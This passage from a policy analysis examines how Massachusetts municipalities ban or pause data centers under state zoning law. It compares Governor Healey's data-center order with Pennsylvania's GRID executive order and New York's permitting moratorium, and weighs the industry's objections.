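*Massachusetts Moratoria* shows that the small towns of Gill and Heath also brought one-year moratoriums on data centers and battery storage to their town meetings in May. Covering both uses in one moratorium is legally risky because state law protects battery storage but not data centers.

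### The law on local bans

Massachusetts cities and towns have broad power to prohibit particular uses of land. Courts normally uphold a zoning rule unless it is unreasonable or has no substantial connection to public health, safety or welfare. The main exceptions are the uses protected by Section 3 of the Zoning Act, which include farms, schools, religious buildings and solar energy but not data centers.

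The attorney general must approve a town's bylaws before they take effect, but not a city's ordinances, as Foley Hoag's *Massachusetts AGO Rejects Yet Another Municipal Solar and Battery Storage Moratorium* explains. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office describes this as a "limited power of disapproval" and presumes that a bylaw is valid, so it reviews whether the bylaw conflicts with state law, not whether it is wise.

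The most useful ruling on data centers came in January 2026, when the attorney general approved both Shutesbury's ban in every district and a moratorium that ran until June, according to the town. The approval doesn't bind a court, and a developer could still sue, but it is good evidence that a complete ban doesn't conflict with state law.

This makes some of the legal advice to cities look cautious. Westfield's lawyers told Councilor Kristen Mello that the city could not go beyond a moratorium. According to WAMC's *Holyoke City Council approves data center ban*, Holyoke's law department noted that the attorney general had approved another community's temporary halt because it was limited in scope and duration. If that community was Shutesbury, the attorney general had also approved a permanent prohibition there. Westfield did have a particular reason for caution because it had already given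 Servistar a permit and a tax deal.

Section 3 limits the reasons a town can give for halting solar projects. In March 2026 the attorney general rejected a temporary halt on solar and battery projects in Blandford, finding that a general wish to study their effects was not a good enough reason. No statute protects data centers, so towns can use that reason to halt them temporarily.

A moratorium still needs clear terms. In June the attorney general rejected two of Worthington's solar and battery moratoriums, partly because they would have lasted either until a set date or until the town changed its zoning, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported. The town could have chosen which of the two applied. Lowell's 360-day limit avoids this problem.

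New Bedford's "indefinite" ban is less certain. In *Zuckerman v. Hadley* (2004), the SJC struck down a town's limit on the rate of new housing because it had no end date. A developer could argue that New Bedford's ban is also a moratorium with no end date. The city's best reply is that it has prohibited one use, as zoning codes often do, and that such a rule needs no expiration date.

A ban can also fail if it frustrates a state law. In 2013 the attorney general rejected Wakefield's total ban on medical marijuana treatment centers for this reason (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Wakefield Fall Annual Town Meeting of November 15, 2012*, 2013). Voters had legalized those centers statewide so that patients could get treatment. A data center developer might make a similar argument based on the 2024 tax exemption, but it would be much weaker, because the exemption makes data centers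 cheaper to build without guaranteeing that every community will have one.

Towns that want to negotiate with developers also face limits on what they can require before a developer applies. The attorney general approved Southborough's data center rules in August but warned that the town can't make an applicant hold neighborhood meetings before filing for a special permit (My Southborough's *AG’s approval of recent Town zoning changes came with cautions*). A town that refused to accept applications until a developer had signed a community benefits agreement could face the same objection.

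### How a ban compares with the order

A ban settles the question before any developer arrives, while the order leaves room for a deal on each project.

| | City ban | The order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centers covered | Any size, unless the city sets a limit | More than 25 MW |
| Who can allow a project | The city council, by changing the zoning | State agencies, once OEJE accepts an agreement, if local zoning allows it |
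| Projects that need no state permit | Covered | Not covered |
| How to remove the rule | Usually a two-thirds council vote | A new order from the governor |

For a community that is sure it doesn't want a data center, the ban is better. Residents don't have to organize against each proposal, and in Holyoke, five of the 13 councilors can keep the ban in place.

But a ban also turns away projects the community might have accepted on good terms. Holyoke gave up a possible $2 million a year without finding out whether Chestnut River would agree to limits on noise and water. Under a special permit rule, the council could have studied the plans and still refused a permit.

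A city that bans data centers can still negotiate to allow one, because a developer can ask the council to change the zoning. In *Durand v. IDC Bellingham* (2003), the SJC upheld a town's rezoning of land for a power plant, though the developer had offered the town $8 million if the plant was built. A city with a ban could bargain in a similar way, and no deal could go ahead without its council's approval. But many developers won't spend months seeking a two-thirds vote when they can build elsewhere, so the city may never receive an offer.

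Some communities are already using bans as a first step toward regulation. By February 2026, Shutesbury was drafting rules that would allow very small data centers, with the smallest category limited to 150 square feet (Town of Shutesbury, 2026). Holyoke's council approved a temporary study committee on October 20 (Garnet, *City Council approves ad hoc committee to study data center development*, 2026). Councilor Meg Magrath-Smith, who voted for the ban, has said the committee isn't meant to undermine it. But WAMC's *Pioneer Valley communities rally against data centers* (2026) reports that the committee's findings could justify a near-ban like Mansfield's. Chestnut River's project would still have been too large, at ten times Mansfield's 2 MW limit.

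## Pennsylvania and New York: a similar order and a moratorium

On August 18, 2026, three weeks before Healey acted, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed Executive Order 2026-05. Like Healey's order, it has a 25 MW threshold and ties state permits to local approval, but the approval must come from the municipality. New York Governor Kathy Hochul had gone further in July by pausing state environmental permits for the largest data centers.

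### From fast track to GRID

Shapiro had spent almost two years trying to speed up data center development. In November 2024 he created the PA Permit Fast Track Program, and data centers made up more than half of the projects it accepted (Malone, 2026, *Shapiro's pivot*). As recently as June 2025 he was promoting Amazon's plan to invest $20 billion in the state. The August order removed every data center from the program. Malone attributes the change to voter opposition before the November election.

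Pennsylvania has far more data center development than Massachusetts. The preamble to *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) cites reports of more than 100 proposals, though developers had applied for permits from the state's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) for only 20. Most of the proposals had no identified user. The state also belongs to PJM, the regional grid where capacity prices rose sharply. PJM's market monitor attributes 46 percent of capacity charges over the last four auctions, or $29.4 billion, to data centers.

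Shapiro's conditions are the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Requirements, which cover energy costs, openness with communities, jobs, and the environment. He announced them in February, and his administration published detailed standards in May. They began as voluntary standards, and the August order made them conditions for streamlined permits and tax incentives, according to *Pennsylvania's Data Center Executive Order Ties Compliance With State's GRID Requirements* (McClure, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

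GRID also includes a requirement to offer community benefits agreements on issues such as noise, traffic, air quality and financial contributions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). In Massachusetts, an unaccepted offer isn't enough.

### Two routes to a permit

The governor's announcement, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Data Center Development* (2026), describes a strict rule. DEP would evaluate an application only if the developer had made a binding commitment to GRID and had local approval. The text of Shapiro's order is looser. It gives developers of projects above 25 MW two routes:

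- **With a GRID commitment.** The developer meets with DEP and signs a consent order and agreement, a contract that binds it to GRID. DEP then reviews applications as they arrive, even if the municipality hasn't decided yet. It can't issue a permit until the developer shows that the project has all its local zoning and subdivision approvals and fits the local comprehensive plan, which sets out a community's long-term goals for its land.
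- **Without a commitment.** DEP doesn't start its review until the project has its local approvals and any water authorizations it needs. It then holds back every permit until it has reviewed all of them. The developer also loses access to state programs that guarantee decision times or refund fees for late decisions.

A developer can therefore reject GRID and still get its permits, but it will get them later. *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (Meyer, 2026) reports that Shapiro is betting developers won't reject it.

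Suppose local and water approvals take 12 months and DEP needs 10 months for its review. A developer that signed could have its permits in month 12 instead of month 22. For the 60 MW center in the earlier lawsuit example, which would earn $10 million a year, avoiding that delay would save about $8 million, but GRID could easily cost more than that.

The tax exemption is probably the stronger incentive. Shapiro ordered the state's revenue department to make sure that new applicants for the data center sales tax exemption comply with GRID. At Pennsylvania's 6 percent rate, the exemption saves $60 million on $1 billion of equipment. Healey cannot offer that incentive while Massachusetts's exemption is closed.

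Some environmental groups object to the early reviews. In an August letter to Shapiro, the Better Path Coalition and No False Climate Solutions PA (2026) asked whether DEP would spend public money on applications that a municipality might later reject. They also pointed out that if DEP had its permits ready on the day of local approval, residents would have to appeal both decisions at once.

### What counts as local approval

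Pennsylvania avoids the main uncertainty in Healey's order, which is who speaks for the community. In Pennsylvania, a coalition of friendly local groups can't replace a township's zoning approval. Dave Sanko, who directs the state association of township supervisors, praised Shapiro for this in the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's collection of supporters' statements, *What They Are Saying* (2026).

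But developers already needed those approvals before they could build. Shapiro's order mainly changes the sequence, so that a developer can't come to a township hearing already holding its state permits. The order gives a township little new power over a data center that its zoning allows by right, whereas in Massachusetts the developer of a covered project would still need someone to sign an agreement. The comprehensive plan could help some Pennsylvania townships, if their plans are stricter than their zoning and DEP gives weight to the difference.

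Pennsylvania municipalities also have weaker zoning powers. The state's courts generally require each of them to allow every lawful use of land somewhere within its borders, so a township can't ban data centers as Holyoke did. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that state planning law gave municipalities no power to halt development while they rewrote their rules. After Shapiro signed his order, one state senator called for a law to let municipalities pause data center development while they revise their rules.

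| | Massachusetts | Pennsylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of project | More than 25 MW | More than 25 MW |
| Local approval | An agreement with "key stakeholders" | All municipal zoning and subdivision approvals |
| Community benefits agreement | Developer must have one | Developer must offer one under GRID |
| Energy | Buy new clean power for a year's consumption, or pay into a fund | Pay for new power and grid upgrades under GRID |
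| Who judges compliance | OEJE for the agreement; permitting agencies for the Framework | DEP |
| If the developer refuses the conditions | No state permits | Slower permits and no sales tax exemption |

The yearly match in Massachusetts adds clean power but does little about peak demand. GRID focuses more on who pays for new supply, which matters more for capacity prices. Shapiro also told his special counsel for energy affordability to press the state's utility commission, which can refuse, for a rule that would cut power to data centers first in a shortage unless they have secured new capacity for all of their demand.

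### Legal force

Both governors acted by executive order, and a later governor could rescind either order. Shapiro has the better legal argument for making permits wait for local approval. His order cites a state planning law under which agencies "shall consider and may rely upon" local plans and zoning when they review permits for facilities. It also cites the state constitution's right to clean air and pure water. Healey's order cites no statute that connects a permit to a community benefits agreement.

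The GRID commitment is also harder to challenge because it is optional. A developer that signed has agreed to the terms, and one that didn't can still get a permit, so both have less to sue over than a Massachusetts developer turned down by that state's environmental agency. The tax condition is easier to challenge. The legislature created the exemption, and a developer could argue that the revenue department's power over forms and procedures doesn't let it add requirements.

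A signed consent agreement also lets Pennsylvania enforce a developer's promises directly, whereas in Massachusetts enforcement falls mostly to the people who signed. The agreement would probably outlast Shapiro's order, because it is a contract. Several of the order's supporters still want a statute. The Pennsylvania House has passed data center bills, but they were stalled in the Senate when Shapiro signed the order.

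Like Healey's order, Pennsylvania's limit on non-disclosure agreements covers agencies under the governor's jurisdiction but not local officials, although a Clearfield County commissioner welcomed it as if it covered them too. The omission matters because officials or staff in nearly half of the municipalities with the state's most prominent data center projects had signed such agreements, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *'Out of the conversation'* (2026). *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Amazon has since decided to end the practice.

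### The first agreements in Pennsylvania

Malone reported that by late October, none of the data centers that had been on the fast track had signed up to GRID. On December 4, DEP announced four agreements, three with Amazon for projects in Falls, Kline and Salem townships and one with the data center company QTS for another project in Salem Township. All four projects already had their local approvals, according to PA Environment Digest's *Shapiro Administration Secures Binding Agreements With Amazon Data Centers* (2026). Jad (2026) wrote in *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro's data center requirements* that Amazon's decision could set the standard for its future projects in western Pennsylvania.

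The most detailed account of the terms is AiSeek's *Amazon and QTS sign GRID agreements for four Pennsylvania data center projects* (2026), a machine-written summary, so the figures need some caution. It lists these commitments:

- at least 32 percent clean power at each site by 2036
- at least 50 permanent jobs and 200 construction jobs at each site
- penalties of $25,000 a day for violations
- $300 million from Amazon over five years to reduce bills for customers of two utilities, PECO and PPL

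The clean power target is much weaker than the full yearly match in Healey's order, although Massachusetts developers can pay a fee instead. Amazon's $300 million resembles the Ratepayer Protection Fund. PECO and PPL together have roughly 3 million electricity customers, so splitting the money evenly would give each customer about $20 a year.

These agreements are a weak test of local consent because the municipalities had already consented. Salem Township approved Amazon's master plan in July 2024, two years before Shapiro's order, and approved QTS's in July 2026. As far as public reporting shows, DEP had not yet refused or delayed a project because a municipality objected.

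Falls Township also shows how long older applications can escape new rules. In November the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) approved 280 gas-fired and three diesel backup generators for Amazon's campus there, according to the Bucks County Beacon's *DEP Approves 280 Gas-Fired and 3 Diesel Generators at Falls Township* (2026). It had already approved 76 diesel generators, so the total is now 359. Amazon applied in April, according to DEP's *DEP to Host Community Meeting on Proposed Air Quality Permit* (2026), but the permit rules in Shapiro's order cover only applications submitted after August 18. Municipal approval doesn't guarantee that neighbors had much say, since residents complained in May that township officials had not kept them informed about the project.

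The permit rules also leave out related infrastructure that isn't itself a data center, according to Sam Robinson's agency slides, *DEP Update*. A separate gas plant that supplies a data center could therefore get its permits under the ordinary process.

No lawsuit against Shapiro's order was publicly known by early December. Columbia Gorge News reported that Shapiro mentioned an unnamed developer in Montgomery County that was suing over local opposition to its project. That dispute concerns the municipality's powers, which a developer is likely to challenge first if it can't get a state permit without local approval.

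### New York's pause

Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026, making New York the first state with a statewide moratorium on large data centers. The order pauses the state Department of Environmental Conservation's discretionary permits, which require the agency's judgment, for any data center capable of using 50 MW or more.

New York's moratorium is based on the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires agencies to consider environmental effects before they approve a project. The Department of Public Service is preparing a generic environmental impact statement, a single study of data centers as a group. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) reports that the pause applies to incomplete applications for both new centers and expansions. Limiting the pause to incomplete applications probably makes it easier to defend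 in court, because New York's legal deadlines for permit decisions generally start once an application is complete.

Hochul called New York's pause a one-year moratorium, but her order has no fixed end date. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the pause lasts until the study is finished. If the study takes a year, permitting could restart around July 2027. Exempt data centers include those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education.

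On June 4 the legislature passed a broader pause, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports. The bill's one-year moratorium would apply to data centers of 20 MW or more. After Hochul issued her own order, the Rockland County Business Journal expected her to veto the bill. Both votes were above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, though lawmakers who vote for a bill don't always vote to override.

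The thresholds make a large difference to smaller projects. A 30 MW center needs an agreement under Healey's order and would fall under the New York bill, but Hochul's pause doesn't cover it. A 20 MW center like the one planned for Holyoke would fall only under the bill.

### Rules or a pause

Fifteen states were considering moratoriums in September, The New Bedford Light reported, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures. Massachusetts senators had rejected a similar moratorium in July. Healey's answer is that Massachusetts has rules instead, but this is only partly convincing because her agencies had not finished writing those rules by early December.

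The best argument for a pause is that a data center lasts for decades, so a permit issued a few months too early can do long-lasting harm. In Lowell, for example, a data center grew in stages while residents argued about the rules. A pause also lets a state study all the proposals together. The Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) reports that Hochul cited utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents as her reasons.

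New York had a more urgent reason to impose a moratorium. In May, developers there were asking to connect nearly 12,000 MW of data centers to the grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). That is about 70 times the load of all the Massachusetts data centers that Baxtel lists. Many of the proposed projects will never be built, but a state processing so many requests at once could approve several large projects before its rules are ready.

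Massachusetts has only one very large active data center proposal, in Sutton, and Healey's order already covers it. Towns can also adopt their own moratoriums, and many have. A statewide pause would therefore add less in Massachusetts than in Pennsylvania, where municipalities lack that power. It would still help if a developer challenged Healey's order before MassDEP had finished its regulations, or if a town signed an agreement before it understood the terms.

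### The industry's case against restrictions

Developers have a reasonable complaint about delay, because a company that has bought land and ordered equipment pays for both while it waits. New York can't tell developers when its pause will end, and Massachusetts sets no time limit for negotiating an agreement. Pennsylvania handles this better because DEP can do its review while the municipality is deciding.

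The industry also warns that investment will move elsewhere. The day after Shapiro signed his order, Marcellus Drilling News' *Shapiro EO Slams Brakes on PA Data Centers, Gas Plants Too* (2026), from the gas industry's trade press, said he had "just destroyed the AI data center industry" in the state. That was clearly wrong, since Amazon and QTS signed within four months and Salem Township approved a 4,500-acre data center district in October. The district's developer represents 194 landowning families and hopes to sell their land for $1.4 billion, according to Bisnow's *Salem Township Approves 4,500-Acre Data Center District* (2026).

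But companies that have already spent heavily in a place are the least likely to leave it. QTS paid 96 landowners in Salem Township more than $500 million for about 1,700 acres, according to Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale*. Its decision to stay is weak evidence of what a developer still choosing a state would do, and nobody can count the projects that companies never proposed. Massachusetts is more at risk of losing such developers than Pennsylvania because its power and land are already expensive.

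Moving away is also getting harder as more states add rules. McClure and colleagues note that the governors of Louisiana, Nebraska and Texas acted on data centers before Healey did. Nearby Vermont is an exception. According to Shaun Robinson's *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers* (2026), Governor Phil Scott vetoed H.727, a bipartisan bill to regulate large data centers, in May. The article adds that in September he was still saying the state needed no new rules of its own.

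The industry's most serious argument is that each town has a reason to want data centers built somewhere else, because people everywhere use them but the noise and exhaust stay near the site. In figures the Bucks County Beacon cited in 2025, 93 percent of Americans agreed that AI data centers are vital to the country, but only 35 percent would vote for one in their hometown. The same article reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects, a total that includes projects developers may still build.

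The argument would be stronger for a power line, which has to cross particular towns. A data center usually has many possible sites, so the industry needs only some communities to be willing. If 35 percent of voters would accept one without special payment, good terms should win over a majority in some places. Salem Township is evidence that willing communities exist, although landowners who stand to make millions have different interests from neighbors who don't sell.

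Local approval can also lead to too many data centers. Salem Township collects tax revenue from its campuses, and its landowners are paid for their land, but customers across PJM pay the higher capacity prices. A township board has little reason to weigh those costs when it votes, so a state that relies on local consent still needs its own rules on energy.
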